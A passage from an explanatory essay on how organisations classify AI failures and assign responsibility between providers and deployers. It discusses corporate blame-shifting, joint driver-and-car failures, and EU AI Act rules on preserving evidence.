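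Companies do use the category to argue about who or what is responsible for a failure. Amazon blamed user error when the Financial Times reported that its coding agent had caused an outage, and Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for its chatbot's answer. The category will also have legal consequences once Article 25 of the AI Act applies, because some deployers that change a system's purpose will take on the provider's duties.

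The MIT CISR scheme is open to this objection even though it treats faults in the model as embedded. It is advice for organisations that adopt the technology, so it leaves them to manage both types of risk and treats the provider mainly as a company to negotiate with. A multinational bank may be able to get quarterly meetings and advance notice of changes, but a small insurer may have to accept the provider's standard terms, since classifying a risk as embedded will not increase its bargaining power.

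Careful classification can also expose a provider's part in what looks like a user's mistake. After crashes involving partly self-driving cars, US road-safety investigators concluded that drivers had stopped watching the road partly because of the manufacturers' design choices. Hoffmann therefore discusses these crashes as joint failures of driver and car, and recommends designing the controls around people's real attention spans and reaction times. An investigator who wrote only "driver error" would have recommended more warnings to drivers instead.

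Who could have prevented a failure and who should pay for the harm are also separate questions. When the insurer's chatbot guesses and a call-centre worker repeats the guess, the provider could have made the chatbot flag uncertain answers and the insurer could have given the worker time to check, and each remains responsible for its own omission.

There is little evidence of how often companies shift blame. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* records denial or avoidance in 288 entries, about 4% of those classified. But the researchers could only count what news articles reported, and they think the true share is higher because silence and delay rarely produce an article. A provider that privately tells a customer to write better prompts would not appear in the figures. The researchers also argue that denial can prolong harm because it keeps information from the regulators and courts that could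 require a correction.

The objection is strongest when a scheme allows only one label and an interested party chooses it. An organisation can reduce the problem by assigning the classification to someone other than the provider or the team that bought the system, and by recording what each party could have done to prevent the failure.

Whoever does this will need evidence. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A deployer could adopt a similar rule for its own failures, switching the system off to contain the harm and then saving the logs, settings and version number before anyone starts repairs.
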